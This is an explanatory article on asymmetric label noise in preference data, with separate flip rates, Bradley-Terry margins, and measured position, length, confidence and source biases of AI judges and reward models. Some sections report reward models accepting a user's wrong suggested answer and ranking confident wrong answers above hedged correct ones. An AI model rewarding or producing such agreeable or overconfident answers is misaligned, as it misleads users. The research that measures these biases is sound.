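# Asymmetric label noise in preference comparisons: separate error rates for each direction of a choice

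## Two error rates for one choice

Asymmetric label noise is error in recorded labels that occurs more often in one direction than in the other. It matters for language models because developers train many of them on preference labels. To produce a preference label, an annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, compares two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and records which is better. Annotators make mistakes, and they may make them more often in one direction. For example, an annotator who likes long answers will often pass over a better short one but seldom pass over a better long one. A single error rate describes this annotator poorly. It is more accurate to use one rate for comparisons in which A is truly better and another for those in which B is.

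Suppose that A is always the longer response. The annotator wrongly records B 5% of the time when A is truly better, and wrongly records A 30% of the time when B is truly better. Estimating these two rates is a separate and hard problem, but we can use the assumed values in calculations.

### From a comparison to a reward

Developers like comparisons partly because people find comparing responses easier than scoring them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater who can't say whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still confidently pick the more accurate of two responses. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the resulting labels as ground truth like that in a mathematical dataset. Reasonable raters disagree, and a rater may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

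The usual bridge from labels to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every response a reward score r. The reward margin u is the score of A minus the score of B, and the chance η that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of that margin:

$$\eta = \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = r(A) - r(B).$$

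At a margin of 0, annotators are equally likely to prefer A or B. At a margin of 1 they prefer A 73% of the time, and at a margin of 3 about 95% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

Training infers scores from recorded choices. Developers fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score to each response, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs, which pushes the recorded winner's score above the loser's. They then train the language model (the policy) to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It minimises the same loss with r replaced by β log(π/π_ref), the scaled log-ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to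 a response. Both methods assume that the winner was recorded correctly.

### Flips and flip rates

A flip is a recorded label that is the opposite of the true one. The two flip rates are ε₊, the chance that the annotator records B when A is truly better, and ε₋, the chance that they record A when B is truly better. The long-answer annotator's values are in brackets.

| | Annotator records A | Annotator records B |
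|---|---|---|
| **A is truly better** | 1 − ε₊ (0.95) | ε₊ (0.05) |
| **B is truly better** | ε₋ (0.30) | 1 − ε₋ (0.70) |

Each row adds up to 1. The columns need not.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the model for preference labels in this form, with each rate below one half. Symmetric noise is the special case ε₊ = ε₋, with the same rate for every pair. In asymmetric noise, also called class-dependent or class-conditional noise in the classification literature, the error rate depends only on which response is truly better, so the two rates may differ. If the rate also varies with the content of the pair, the noise is instance-dependent. Nishimori and colleagues concede that real preference data often look like this, since annotators are more likely to mislabel two similar responses than two very different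 ones.

The error ratio is one flip rate divided by the other, here ε₋/ε₊ = 0.30/0.05 = 6. It measures how unequal the two rates are but not how high they are, so an annotator with rates of 1% and 6% has the same ratio but far fewer wrong labels.

The labels carry information about the truth as long as ε₊ + ε₋ is less than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, then 1 − ε₊ = ε₋, so the annotator records A equally often whichever response is better, and the label carries no information. One of the rates can exceed one half while the sum stays below 1. An annotator with ε₊ = 0.05 and ε₋ = 0.60 gets most of the B-better comparisons wrong, but a label of A is still some evidence that A is better.

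### How many of the labels are wrong

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comparisons, A is truly better in 500 and B in the other 500. When A is better, the long-answer annotator records A 475 times and B 25 times. When B is better, the same annotator records B 350 times and A 150 times. A therefore gets 625 labels, or 62.5%, although it is better in only half the comparisons. Of those 625 labels, 150 (24%) are wrong, compared with 25 (6.7%) of the 375 labels for B.

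The 24% and 6.7% are the shares of each recorded label that are wrong, whereas a flip rate is the share of comparisons with a given true preference that are recorded wrongly. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) call the first kind of error contamination and the second label flipping, and connect them by Bayes' rule. They argue that the more convenient description depends on the problem. Contamination suited theirs, which was to build a detector that tells neutrons from gamma rays, because physicists cannot get a pure sample of either and so naturally work with the proportion of gamma rays in the sample labeled "neutron". With preference labels, flip rates are closer to the annotator's habits, while an auditor who checks the "A" labels measures contamination.

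The link between the two runs through how often each response is truly better, and it is easy to underrate how much that matters. Here is the same annotator, with the same flip rates, on three sets of comparisons:

| A truly better in | Annotator records A in | Wrong among "A" labels | Wrong among "B" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs | 43.0% | 55.8% | 1.8% |
| 50% of pairs | 62.5% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
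| 80% of pairs | 82.0% | 7.3% | 22.2% |

In the last row, the "B" labels are wrong more often than the "A" labels, although the annotator is still biased towards A. Symmetric noise can also produce unequal error rates between the labels. If both flip rates are 10% and A is truly better in 80% of the pairs, 2.7% of the "A" labels are wrong and 30.8% of the "B" labels are. An auditor who finds that one kind of label is wrong more often therefore also needs the base rate to tell whether the noise is asymmetric.

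### Honest disagreement

The two error rates are defined relative to a true label, but it is not obvious what that is for preferences. If a pair has a reward margin of 1 in favour of A, about 27 of 100 careful annotators will prefer B under the Bradley-Terry model. These annotators have made no error, and η already includes their disagreement. A flip happens when an error-free annotator would have chosen A but the label is B, for example because the actual annotator was careless or was swayed by length.

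Simulations distinguish random variation in choice from label flips by generating them in separate steps. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) is a reinforcement-learning study that compares stretches of behaviour instead of texts. Its simulated annotator first draws a label at random, with a probability that depends on the reward difference, and then flips it with a separate fixed probability. An oracle label, by contrast, always goes to the option with the higher reward. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise draws clean labels from a Bradley-Terry model and counts a label as flipped only if the simulation then reverses it.

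On this convention the true label of a comparison is the clean draw, and the chance q that the annotator records A is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_+)\,\eta + \varepsilon_-\,(1-\eta).$$

The first term covers comparisons where the clean draw is A and is not flipped, and the second covers comparisons where the clean draw is B and is flipped. With η = 0.5 and the long-answer annotator's rates, q is 0.625, which matches the count above.

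Other work treats the true label as certain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, set the true preference probability of the better response to 1, so every label for the other response counts as noise. They call this standard practice. The assumption is convenient, and it may be close to the truth for questions with one right answer. Where tastes differ, it counts minority opinion as error, which can affect many labels. In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model differed from their noiseless counterparts in 33.6% of 300,000 cases. The paper calls this preference noise, although no labels had been flipped. Wang and colleagues put the usual proportion of noisy pairs in real preference datasets at 20% to 40%, but we can't tell from that figure alone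 how much of the disagreement is error.

The choice of convention can even produce asymmetry where there is none. Suppose that no annotator ever flips a label, and that the reward margin is 2.94 when the long response has the higher reward but only 0.85 when the short one does. Treating the higher-reward response as the correct choice then gives an "error" rate of 5% in the first case and 30% in the second. These are exactly the long-answer annotator's rates, but here they come entirely from honest disagreement, which is more common when the rewards are closer. Blanchard and colleagues draw a similar distinction for classification in general. When two classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and label noise is a further source of error.

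### Which response is A?

In most classification problems, the classes come with the data. In spam filtering, for example, marking spam as safe is a different error from marking a safe email as spam. A comparison has no built-in classes. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that swapping the two responses inverts the label, so the pair (A, B) with the label A and the pair (B, A) with the label B are the same piece of data. The false positive rate and the false negative rate therefore coincide. Defining two separate error rates requires a rule that fixes which response is called A, based on something other than the label.

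| Rule | A is | What ε₋ then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | the response in the first position on the annotator's screen | how often a better second response loses to the first |
| Property | the longer response | how often a better short response loses to a longer one |
| Source | the response from model X | how often a better response from model Y loses to one from X |

Length is the most familiar property, but any attribute that a program can measure would work. Some pairs have no direction under a given rule, such as two responses of equal length under the length rule or two samples from the same model under the source rule.

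Nishimori and colleagues illustrate asymmetric noise that depends on the source of a response with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. With GPT-4's response as A, the rates are ε₊ = 0 and ε₋ = 1. This example lies outside their own model, which restricts both rates to below one half. Because the two rates add up to 1, the annotator's labels give no information about quality.

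Error rates measured under one rule do not carry over to another. The long-answer annotator's flip rates are 5% and 30% when the labels are sorted by length. If the longer response appears in the first slot half the time, whichever response is better, sorting the same labels by slot gives a flip rate of 17.5% in both directions. Any description of this annotator's errors as asymmetric should therefore state which rule was used.

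People often store preference data in a format that loses the direction of the errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual format as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The two datasets that Nishimori and colleagues used for their language-model experiments, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback Binarized, have this form. In the count of 1,000 comparisons, the "chosen, rejected" format leaves 825 pairs in the right order and 175 in the wrong order, but it does not separate the 150 errors that favoured the longer response from the 25 that favoured the shorter. Calling the chosen response A does not help, because every label then reads A, which makes ε₊ 0 and ε₋ 1 whoever did the annotating.

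Anyone can recover length by counting the words again, but slot and source are lost unless whoever collected the data kept them. The format can also shape methods. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start with a neutral pair of responses, two flip rates that may vary from pair to pair, and two weights, one for each possible observed label. For training, they merge the two weights into one network, reasoning that the data already supply the preference relation. The network's inputs are the sum and the difference of the two responses' implicit rewards, and exclude length, slot and source.

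### From one rate to two

The mathematics is older than preference training. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studied a learner who receives correctly chosen examples with unreliable labels. Its Classification Noise Process reverses each label independently, with a single unknown probability below one half. In the paper's example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers, but inspectors sometimes overlook a smuggler's stash and sometimes catch an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in the luggage. The first error is presumably much more common than the second, but the model gives both the same rate.

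With that simplification, Angluin and Laird proved that, given a finite set of candidate rules and enough examples, the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels is with high probability approximately correct. They also showed how this can fail when the noise rate depends on the example. For example, suppose there are two kinds of example, both truly positive. The rare kind makes up a tenth of all cases and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the common kind is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, so fewer than half are wrong overall, but a rule that wrongly calls the rare kind negative fits better, disagreeing with only 47.2%.

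Most later theory kept the single rate, as Blanchard and colleagues recount, and typically assumed that each example has one certain correct label. Under those conditions, collecting more noisy data and training on it without correction is usually enough, which may be why the single-rate model lasted. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still presents it as a canonical example of benign noise.

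An early exception is *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, in which Blum and Mitchell (1998) proved results for what they called "lopsided" noise. They wanted to classify web pages with few hand-made labels by using a weak clue, such as the words "my advisor" in a link, to produce rough labels for training a second learner on the pages themselves. Such a clue need not be wrong equally often on both classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) then treated class-conditional noise in general, where each class has its own flip rate and the two rates add up to less than 1. They derived corrected losses for training under this noise.

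Preference learning also began with one error rate, and separate rates came later. Robust DPO, a 2024 method that Natarajan also co-authored, assumes a single symmetric rate, and Wang and colleagues still do so in 2026. Nishimori and colleagues introduced separate rates for the two directions in 2025, but argued in the same paper that the two can be merged into one for reward modelling.

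## How one-sided the errors of people and AI judges are

The long-answer annotator's flip rates of 5% and 30% are assumed. Researchers have measured asymmetries mainly in AI judges, which are language models prompted to compare two responses, and in reward models. The gap between the two rates is often 25 percentage points or more, but the favoured side varies by judge and task. There is much less evidence about people.

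### First slot or second

Asymmetry between slots is the easiest kind to test, because an experimenter can show the same pair in both orders. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight judges from the Qwen2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families this way. It used 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, assistant replies compared for helpfulness, and assistant replies compared for harmlessness. The human label counted as the truth. On average, the judges agreed with it 63.03% of the time when the human-chosen response came first and 69.30% when it came second. If A is the response in the first slot, ε₊ is therefore about 37% and ε₋ about 31%.

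That is a mild asymmetry, but the average conceals stronger ones. Here are the flip rates for each task, averaged over the judges:

| Task | A better first response loses (ε₊) | A better second response loses (ε₋) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 43% | 24% |
| Helpfulness | 34% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 32% | 41% |

The direction reverses on harmlessness, probably because of the question's wording. The prompt for that task asks which response is *more harmful*, so the preference label goes to the response the judge did not name. A judge that tends to name the second response therefore favours the first. Six of the judges have results for all three tasks (the two Llama models gave too many invalid answers on harmlessness), and five of those six lean towards naming the same slot in all three. The same tendency can thus produce opposite asymmetries in the labels, which partly cancel out when the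 tasks are pooled.

Individual judges differ even more. On summaries, Qwen2 7B favoured the first slot, while Llama 3.1 70B favoured the second. Llama agreed with people only 27.53% of the time when the better summary came first, but 93.80% when it came second, so its flip rates are about 72% and 6%. These add up to less than 100%, so its labels still carry information. If both orders are equally common, its rare votes for the first summary are right 82% of the time, and its votes for the second only 56%.

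Errors in the human labels inflate both flip rates. If people mislabelled 20% of the pairs and their mistakes were unrelated to the judges', the judges' average flip rates would be about 26% and 20% instead of 37% and 31%. The difference would still be 6 points, because each pair appears in both orders and a wrong human label has the same effect in each. The error ratio, however, would fall from 0.83 to 0.76.

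For the same reason, showing every pair in both orders reveals the difference between the flip rates even when nobody knows which response is better. A judge that picks the same slot both times has made exactly one mistake, whichever response deserved to win. If f is the share of all choices that go to the first slot, then

$$\varepsilon_- - \varepsilon_+ = 2f - 1.$$

The levels of the two rates remain unknown, but this is enough to interpret several studies that have no true labels.

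*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyses an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five language models, all old by now, chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. In the 27 runs that recorded the order of the texts, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 0.109 to 0.923. The lowest share came from GPT-3.5 judging film summaries. Its error rate when the better text came first (ε₊) must exceed its error rate when the better text came second (ε₋) by 78 points. The highest share came from Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions. Its ε₋ was 85 points above its ε₊, so it was wrong at least 85% of the time when the better text came second. In the median run, the order of the texts determined the choice on 40% of the items.

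These habits also vary within a single judge. Żatuchin found that the first text won 11% of the time in one run of a GPT-3.5 film comparison and 49% of the time in another run of the same comparison that day.

Slot effects persist in newer judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) swapped the order of summaries from the SummEval benchmark and examined the pairs for which a judge's verdict changed with the order:

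| Judge | Pairs affected by order | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Almost all of Claude Haiku 4.5's order-driven choices go in one direction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's are fewer and far more balanced. Percentages computed from these rows would overstate the gap in flip rates, because the table leaves out the pairs on which the judge was consistent.

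*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini leaned the opposite way, towards the first slot. The response shown first won the majority of repeated verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. For GPT-4.1-mini the count was 17 of 29, which is compatible with chance. The sample is small, and there were no true labels, so some of the first responses may have won because they were better. Still, GPT-4o-mini's strong lean towards the second slot on SummEval does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere, so developers have to measure a judge's slot asymmetry on the task and prompt they plan to use.

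Using a more capable judge does not remove the problem either, at least for images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) asked three models which of two images people had preferred, using the test set of HPDv3, a collection of human comparisons of generated images. Each model saw every pair in the benchmark's original order and then with the two images swapped.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed | Gap |
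|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 points |

If the preferred image was always in the same position in the original order, Gemini's two flip rates are 8.3% and 38.5%. If its position varied, each accuracy mixes both directions, and the flip rates actually differ by more than 30 points. The gap is large in both cases and barely shrinks from the weakest judge to the strongest. The instructions had a larger effect, and the gap fell to between 8.9 and 10.3 points when the judges received written criteria that drew on examples of human preferences.

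A single pair of error rates for slot also averages over easy and hard comparisons. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that slot matters most when the two responses are close in quality. The noise is therefore partly instance-dependent, and a test set made up mostly of close comparisons will show a wider asymmetry than one where the better response is obvious.

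### Longer or shorter

A common measure of length bias is accuracy when the longer response is better minus accuracy when the shorter one is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, uses this definition. If A is the longer response, this difference equals ε₋ − ε₊, which is 25 points for the long-answer annotator.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report both error rates for two reward models that they trained on human labels from Anthropic's HH dataset. They tested the models on about 5,000 other pairs, again treating the human label as correct.

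| Reward model built on | A better long response loses (ε₊) | A better short response loses (ε₋) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 43.1% | 2.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 19.1% | 52.4% | 2.7 |

The Qwen model's gap of 24 points is close to the long-answer annotator's, but its errors are common in both directions, so the ratio between its two error rates is 2.2 instead of 6. The Gemma model is wrong slightly more than half the time when people preferred the shorter response.

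Overall accuracy does not reveal this imbalance. People had chosen the longer response in 58% of the test pairs, so a model that ranked responses by length alone would agree with them 58% of the time, with ε₊ at 0 and ε₋ at 1. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of the Qwen model whose scores track length less closely. Its flip rates, 26.4% and 34.3%, were far more even than the original's. But its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.75% compared with 70.14%, so anyone choosing by overall accuracy alone would have picked the more biased original.

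Noisy human labels are a bigger problem here than they were for slot, because people's mistakes may depend on length. Suppose a perfect judge is scored against labels from the long-answer annotator, on pairs where the longer response is better half the time. The judge would agree with 93.3% of the labels that favour the shorter response but only 76% of those that favour the longer one, because the other 24% are wrong. It would therefore appear biased towards short responses. If the HH labels are biased towards longer responses, the reward models' real gaps are probably wider than the measured ones.

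One way to avoid this problem is to use questions with checkable answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding.

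None of the five did. The oldest, a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, was at chance with answers of ordinary length but usually ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models erred in the other direction and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. Length bias can therefore run in either direction, although the usual complaint is that judges favor verbose answers. The test never sets a padded wrong answer against a short correct one, so it shows how length affects how often correct answers are preferred but does not give both flip rates.

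Other AI judges also differ in how often they choose the longer of two responses. In *REPA* (2025), a benchmark for Russian-language text, GigaChat Lite chose it up to 56.82% of the time, depending on the type of error examined, while GigaChat Max and T-Lite stayed below 40%. The judges therefore disagree with each other, but a judge that picks the longer response 40% of the time is biased only if the longer response should win more or less often than that.

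Length is often a proxy for something else, such as how much information an answer appears to contain. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* split a benchmark by whether the more informative answer was also the preferred one. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges scored above 65%. When the study rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. By a rough calculation, if A is the more informative answer, a judge that scores 65% on the first mix and 52% on the second has flip rates of about 12% when A is better and 84% when B is better. Its score on the original benchmark would come mostly from the mix of pairs, because the more informative answer was usually the right choice.

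### Confident answers and agreeable ones

Confident wording has a similar effect on reward models. Fein and colleagues took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before some answers. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also ranked a wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, although the hedged version is more honest.

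If A is the more confident answer, these results show that hedging raises ε₋, the rate at which a better but less confident answer loses. The results come from models rather than annotators. A reward model can learn this bias from labels that reward confidence, but also from how confidence and quality are paired in its training data, so we can't tell from these results how much of the error was in the labels.

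The clearest measurements of both rates in this group concern agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's message, sometimes correct and sometimes not, and recorded how often the reward model sided with it. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without a suggestion. Taking A to be the user's answer gives:

| Reward model | Rejects the user's correct answer (ε₊) | Accepts the user's wrong answer (ε₋) | Error ratio |
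|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.4% | 58.3% | over 100 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 4.1% | 23.7% | 5.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 10.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 16.0% | 43.1% | 2.7 |
| DeBERTa | 39.8% | 63.3% | 1.6 |

Skywork-Qwen-8B behaves much like the long-answer annotator, but its bias is toward a property other than length. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never rejects a correct suggestion but accepts most of the wrong ones. DeBERTa has the lowest error ratio but is the worst of the five, because it accepts wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones.

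These numbers are similar to flip rates but not the same, because the questions offered more than two answers. Each model faced only questions it could answer unaided, so ignorance can't explain the errors, though it also means the five models faced different sets of questions.

### Whose text it is

The experiment that Żatuchin re-analysed tested whether language models favour text written by other language models. It covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 films, and the re-analysis includes 21,828 valid choices. For products, the models chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, while people chose it 36% of the time.

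How large an error this is depends on what we accept as the truth. Let A be GPT-4's text. If people's choices were the true labels, even a model that always chose GPT-4's description when it was better would need an ε₋ of at least 64% to choose GPT-4's text 77% of the time, and at least 92% to choose it 95% of the time. But a product description has no checkable winner, so the experiment shows a large disagreement between models and people, not who is wrong. GPT-4's descriptions may have been better, in which case people made some of the errors.

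Żatuchin also found evidence against the common suspicion that a model favours its own writing. The study estimated how often each model would choose its own text, given how attractive that text was to every model and how much the model liked machine-written text in general. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than this estimate (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The design had a 97% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, so a large effect is unlikely in these data, though a small one is possible. The asymmetry follows a rule in which A is the text that any model wrote, rather than the text that the judge itself wrote.

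The order of the options can easily distort such comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the comparisons that involved its own product descriptions, but in only 26% of those with other models' descriptions. Since each pair appeared in both orders, this pulled the share for its own text towards one half, and the model seemed to favour its own descriptions 19.5 points less than those of other models. Among the items where it picked the same description in both orders, the difference was 1.9 points in favour of its own.

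Earlier work had found more self-preference. Żatuchin applied the same method to results from Tan and colleagues (2024) and obtained an extra 14.8 points for a model's own text. But the models in that study were choosing whether to answer a question from a retrieved passage or a generated one. A passage that a model wrote itself repeats what the model has already learned, so a preference for it may have little to do with authorship, and the models favoured text from their own model family almost as much. Żatuchin also cites a study by Chen and colleagues that measured self-preference against reliable judgments of quality. Rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, which suggests that much of it is a preference for familiar style.

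Reward models have a weak version of this preference. Fein and colleagues calculated how typical each of 4,800 responses was of ten language models and compared this with their five reward models' scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some for individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Responses that resemble a particular model's writing could also differ in quality, so these correlations can't be converted into error rates.

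### People

As noted above, people chose the longer response in 58% of the HH test pairs and chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 36% of the time. Neither figure gives a flip rate, because there is no independent standard for which choices were correct.

Different error rates could produce the 58%. An annotator who never made a mistake would produce it if the longer response were better in 58% of the pairs, and the long-answer annotator would produce it if the longer response were better in only 43%. Zhao and colleagues write that human raters disproportionately favour longer outputs, but they concede that thorough answers tend to be long and that users sometimes ask for detail. Raters therefore prefer the longer response partly because it is sometimes better.

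The 36% leans in the opposite direction from the AI judges' preference, so whatever makes GPT-4's product descriptions so attractive to language models did not have the same effect on people. An asymmetry measured on an AI judge is therefore weak evidence about a human annotator's asymmetry, and a dataset that mixes labels from both may contain errors that lean in opposite directions.

This section has no measured human flip rates for any of the rules (slot, length, confidence and source). In the most relevant older result, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that people accepted a model's wrong answers more often after developers had trained it on human feedback. This fits the idea that people make more errors in favour of persuasive answers. But the evaluators judged one answer at a time, so the study didn't measure how often people would choose a persuasive wrong answer over a plain correct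 one.

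## How unequal error rates change the learned reward and the policy

Even without measured flip rates for people, we can work out what any given pair of rates would do to training. The starting point is the chance q that the annotator records A, which rearranges to

$$q = \varepsilon_- + (1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-)\,\eta.$$

### Where the recorded majority changes sides

For the long-answer annotator, q = 0.30 + 0.65η, where η is the true preference probability for the longer response, so q ranges only from 0.30 to 0.95. The factor of 0.65 shrinks a 10-point difference in η to a 6.5-point difference in q. This factor depends only on the sum of the two error rates, so an annotator who errs 17.5% of the time in each direction would have the same one.

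Separately, the gap between the two rates moves the midpoint. When two responses are equally good, q is 0.5 + (ε₋ − ε₊)/2, or 62.5% here. The labels overstate support for the longer response whenever η is below ε₋/(ε₊ + ε₋), which is 86% for this annotator. Above that point, the longer response should win so often that flips remove more of its labels than they add, so the labels understate its support.

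Setting q to 0.5 gives the point at which the recorded majority changes sides:

$$\eta^* = \frac{0.5-\varepsilon_-}{1-\varepsilon_+-\varepsilon_-} = \frac{0.20}{0.65} \approx 0.31.$$

In pairs with η between 0.31 and 0.5, most error-free annotators would choose the shorter response, but the longer one gets most of the labels. At η = 0.4, for example, the shorter response would get 60% of the labels without errors but actually gets 44%. To get half the labels, its true reward must exceed the longer response's by log(0.45/0.20) = 0.81. Taking a majority vote over more labels for the same pair makes the wrong result more likely. At η = 0.4, a single label favours the longer response 56% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 independent annotators would favour it about 89% of the time.

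The damage depends on how many pairs fall in that range, which may be very few in a dataset of lopsided comparisons. But if ε₋ reaches one half, the turning point drops to 0, and the longer response is recorded as preferred more often than not in every pair, however bad it is. The Gemma reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested, with error rates of 19.1% and 52.4%, would have this effect if used as an annotator. With symmetric noise below one half, the turning point is always 0.5, so the noise doesn't change which response the majority prefers in any pair.

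### The margin that training learns

Reward models and DPO both fit recorded choices by maximum likelihood. If a pair has many labels, a share q of them for A, the average loss at a reward margin u is

$$-q\log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its slope is σ(u) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(u) = q. The learned margin is therefore the log-odds of q:

$$\hat u = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Qu and colleagues derive this result for DPO, where u is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Clean labels would have given the true margin, log(η/(1 − η)). The table compares the two margins for the long-answer annotator and for a symmetric annotator with a flip rate of 17.5%. Positive margins favour the longer response.

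| η | True margin | Learned, symmetric (17.5% both ways) | Learned, long-answer annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.34 | −0.70 |
| 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.82 | −0.28 |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.26 | +0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | +0.51 |
| 0.60 | +0.41 | +0.26 | +0.80 |
| 0.80 | +1.39 | +0.82 | +1.52 |
| 0.95 | +2.94 | +1.34 | +2.41 |

Symmetric noise shrinks the margins, large ones more than small ones, but never changes their sign. The long-answer annotator gives the longer of two equally good responses a lead of 0.51 and reverses the order at η = 0.4.

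The effect is largest on clear wins, where every error-free annotator would choose the same response. Clean labels push the margin on these pairs up without limit, but flips cap it at a level that depends on the flip rate. The cap is log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 when the longer response is the clear winner and log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 when the shorter one is. The earlier example of honest disagreement has the same margins, so training would fit the same reward model to those labels, although none of them were flips.

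More data helps with symmetric noise. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that, under their assumptions about the data, a model trained with symmetric flips still ranks almost all new pairs correctly if the better and worse responses are well separated and there are enough examples. The number of examples required for this guarantee grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. A flip rate of 17.5% therefore requires about 2.4 times as many examples as clean labels, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many. With the long-answer annotator, more data only brings the learned margin closer to 0.51 for two responses whose margin should be 0.

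### When the shift becomes a reward for length

So far each pair has had its own margin, but a reward model scores each response separately, from the prompt and the response's text. It can therefore learn a labelling bias only if the text shows which responses the bias favours. Length, hedges and bold type are all visible in the text, and a response's style may reveal its source, but the text does not show which response the annotator saw first. If each response appears equally often in both positions, an annotator who favours the first position affects the reward model in the same way as one with the same error rate in both directions.

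When the property is visible, the reward model also generalises it. Suppose that three equally good responses differ only in length, and that the long-answer annotator compares each pair equally often. The longer response gets 62.5% of the labels in all three comparisons, so fitting each comparison exactly would require a margin of 0.51. No set of scores can fit all three, because the margin between the longest and shortest responses must equal the sum of the two smaller margins. The best fit has a margin of 0.34 at each step and 0.69 between the shortest and longest. The reward model has learned a score that keeps rising with length, even though the annotator only cared which response was longer.

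A reward model may also favour length for reasons other than wrong labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs in which the chosen text was shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, prompt included). Its scores still correlated with length (0.53) on a separate benchmark. Longer answers may have been better in that benchmark, but another result is harder to explain that way. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's HH dataset, and the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped at random half the time contain no preference, so the tendency to score by length must have come from the model or its training.

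### Why averaging does not remove the bias

A common hope is that a large dataset will dilute the errors of a few biased annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue against this with a simple model. They suppose that annotators who work under sustained stress or with distressing material start to favour certain responses, such as those that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises the chance of preferring such a response from p₀ by δ, the average over all labels is

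$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

The shift fδ doesn't depend on the number of labels. It remains even if the annotators work independently, as long as the state biases their choices in the same direction. Only shifts that average to zero shrink as the dataset grows.

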